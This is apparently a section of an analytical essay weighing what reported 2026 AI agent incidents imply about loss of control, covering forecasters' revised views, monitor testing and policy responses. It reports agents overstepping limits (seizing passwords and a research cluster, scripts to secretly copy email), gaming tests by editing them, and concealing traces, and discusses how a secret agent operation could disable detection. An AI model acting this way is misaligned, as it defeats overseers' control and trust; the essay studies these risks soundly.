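In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded on AI as Normal Technology that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and therefore how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now call control an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, though they still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

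They believe their central expectation of continuity has held up. Agents misbehaved, and the public found out, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The Indian Express summarises their position similarly, saying that the agents were working on tasks people had set them, people could still intervene, and there is little evidence so far that the agents have persistent goals of their own.

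The earlier invented numbers show how someone can revise a view this much without abandoning it. Suppose the reassuring view has two equally likely versions, one in which companies are careful and one in which they are careless but can still regain control.

| View | Belief before | Chance of such an incident | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will be able to correct advanced AI | 20% | 90% | 27% |
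| Correctable, careful companies | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Correctable, careless companies | 40% | 100% | 61% |

The incident is much stronger evidence that companies are careless than that nobody will be able to correct AI. But the probabilities used to weigh it have to be the ones a person would have given before it happened. Someone who had expected companies to be careful, and so gave the incident a 20% chance if the reassuring view was true, should have raised her belief in the worrying view from 20% to 53%, even if she decided afterwards that she had expected carelessness all along.

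#### Objections to the comparison with electricity

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it normal. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show what the technology will do once they have adopted it. The reply also objects to arguing from continuity, since upheaval could still come even though past predictions of it were wrong.

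It also disputes how Narayanan and Kapoor describe the uncertainty. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. Astronomers were in that position in 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth and then ruled out an impact after more observations. The critic thinks AI is more like nuclear war, where the risk depends on events that nobody can observe in advance. Both views seem partly right. Researchers can test whether a particular barrier holds against a particular model, but they can't measure now how carefully companies will behave in five years.

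The critic's chess example bears more directly on control. Garry Kasparov argued for years after losing to a computer in 1997 that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the person no longer added anything. If the same happened with AI agents, a human supervisor could still have the power to intervene but not know when to use it. Chess suits machines unusually well, though, because its rules never change and every game ends with a clear result.

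### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, published her personal view two days after their report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she admits that she had been wrong beforehand about how many agents had cooperated and what they were trying to achieve.

She compared the attack with typical cheating from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. Compared with that starting point, she wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that after another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and she thought leading models would probably be capable of this within six months. The agents could recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to detect the operation,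 while the company handed over more and more of its work. Governments and armed forces might depend on those models by then.

She gave a timescale of six months only for the secret operation, and wrote that the later steps seemed plausible. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months.

Cotra had read far more of the evidence than most of her critics, and she presented the 50% as a feeling. Even so, it is hard to know what the figure measures, because the distance combines the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious they are and how much they deceive, and nobody knows how to add these together. Part of the jump also came from the conditions of OpenAI's test, in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. An agent working alone on a coding task has nobody to conspire with. To estimate how much the models themselves had changed, researchers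 would have to test older ones in the same conditions.

Her forecast also depends on AI systems having a goal that outlasts any one task, since they would need one to run a secret operation that recruited later models. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that would soon end.

### Do visible failures mislead?

People tend to repair the failures they can see, so visible failures may exaggerate the danger. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself to about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls that the response included a dedicated emergency team. Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

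This objection depends on how good the repairs are. A company can close the route that one group of agents used without changing the training that made them look for it. Public alarm may also fade. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer who had counted on society to react still expects it to, but complains that most people have not yet woken up.

The opposite worry is that the worst failures are invisible, because a system conceals them or because they appear only in more capable systems. Cotra thinks that the July agents could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, so anyone looking only for harm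 would have missed the case.

Companies can partly check for concealment by testing their monitoring. Suppose a company plants 100 known violations among its agents' records and its monitors catch 30. If the same monitors have caught 90 real violations, the best estimate is that there were 300 real violations and 210 went unnoticed. If the monitors had instead caught 90 of the planted violations, the estimate would be that only about 10 real ones went unnoticed. The method assumes that real violations are no harder to spot than planted ones, but a skilled deceiver could make them harder to spot.

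Monitoring a less capable system cannot reveal a failure that appears only at a higher level of ability. For example, Pan and colleagues' traffic agents merged normally until they were capable enough to find that never merging scored higher.

Both objections can be right. If companies keep fixing the failures they see, obvious failures will become rarer, and a larger share of those that remain will be hard to detect. A forecast based on present failures would then overestimate the number of future ones and could underestimate their average severity.

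### From gaming a score to seeking power

A system that games a score aims, at most, for a higher score. A power-seeking system gathers resources and influence that would help with many goals, and it may resist correction because correction would stop it. The two can look alike for a while. A student who breaks into the school office to learn how the examiners will mark his essay may also steal a set of keys. If he throws them away after the exam, he was only cheating, but if he keeps them and starts copying other keys, he is gathering access he could use for other purposes.

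In July, the agents collected passwords and computing resources, and they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. At a summit in November, Stuart Russell described this as a "significant loss of control", according to the Hindustan Times. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore still switch them off. Most of what the agents did can be explained more simply by the test they were trying to pass.

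Observing agents that have already passed their task would be more informative. Researchers could give them spare time and working passwords, then see whether they tried to keep or extend their access. They could also announce a shutdown that would not affect the agents' scores. If an agent resisted, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as cheating for a higher score.

A negative result would be only partly reassuring, because the influence-seeking program in Christiano's second story would behave well if it recognised the test. It is also plausible that if developers keep rewarding agents on tasks where extra access helps, the agents could learn to seek access whether or not the current task needs it. Whether this has happened can't be determined from the July records.

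Power-seeking matters most for the third and fourth premises. A swarm that optimised only for a score could still crash a hospital's computers, and people could die before anyone intervened. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next lead a swarm to attack hospitals. But once staff had found the cause, nothing would be working to stop them from fixing it. Permanent loss of control is much easier to imagine if something resists the repair, or if people depend on AI so much that they won't switch it off.

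### Does the distant danger distract from present harm?

Some critics object mainly to the attention given to the inference from present failures to advanced AI. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) criticises AI's promoters for spreading the story of a malign superintelligence. It lists job losses, opaque decisions by algorithms and misinformation among the "more real and immediate" threats.

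Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) describes their three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

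This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worry about one danger crowds out worry about the other. The experiments are less informative about governments, because a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between the dangers, whereas a survey participant can worry about both. Reading a few headlines also does not reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

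These experiments can't test the version of the claim made by Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist. She told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous when a harm is spectacular and as a misused tool when it is mundane, which shifts responsibility away from them in both cases. She also argued that if only the builders of a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks, and that "catastrophic framing relocates regulation into the future tense". Researchers could test that last claim by comparing what legislators did about present harms before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

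The 2026 incidents only partly fit her complaint. California sued OpenAI over them under ordinary public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so alarm about rogue agents did not stop the state from acting on what had already happened.

### What each diagnosis implies

People who disagree about the incidents often favour different responses. The Indian Express proposes better security where containment is weak and better alignment where objectives are badly specified. It says the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if agents start to defeat serious attempts to control them. Accumulating harm needs a separate response.

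| Diagnosis | Main response | Evidence against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak containment | Isolate tests, restrict access, monitor agents | Agents keep escaping from well-built barriers |
| Badly specified objectives | Change the rewards and check for gaming | Better rewards make no difference |
| Accumulating harm | Watch how systems interact, keep people able to take over | Recovery stays quick as people delegate more |
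| Resistance to correction | Slow the development of more capable systems | Serious barriers keep holding against stronger agents |

Several of these responses make sense under more than one diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, which would give companies a reason to improve their barriers whatever caused the problem. They think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger* warns that liability law centres on one actor, one action and one harm, and may fail when thousands of interactions contribute to the damage.

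The normal-technology view does not excuse inaction on present harms. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, reads the 2025 essay as an argument against aggressive laws aimed at superintelligence, because anything lawmakers prepare now would be misdirected. The reviewer adds that the argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs.

The greater the loss a precaution would cause, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and that either better barriers or a pause would halve its probability. If better barriers would cause a loss of 1 unit, they are worth adopting when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. If a pause would cause a loss of 20 units, the chance has to be above 40%. Someone who moved from 20% to 27% after Hugging Face should therefore support better barriers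 but not a pause, while someone at 56% should support both. These thresholds depend heavily on the figure of 100 units. A person who thinks human extinction would be a thousand times worse than that could support the pause at 20%, without having learned anything from the incidents.
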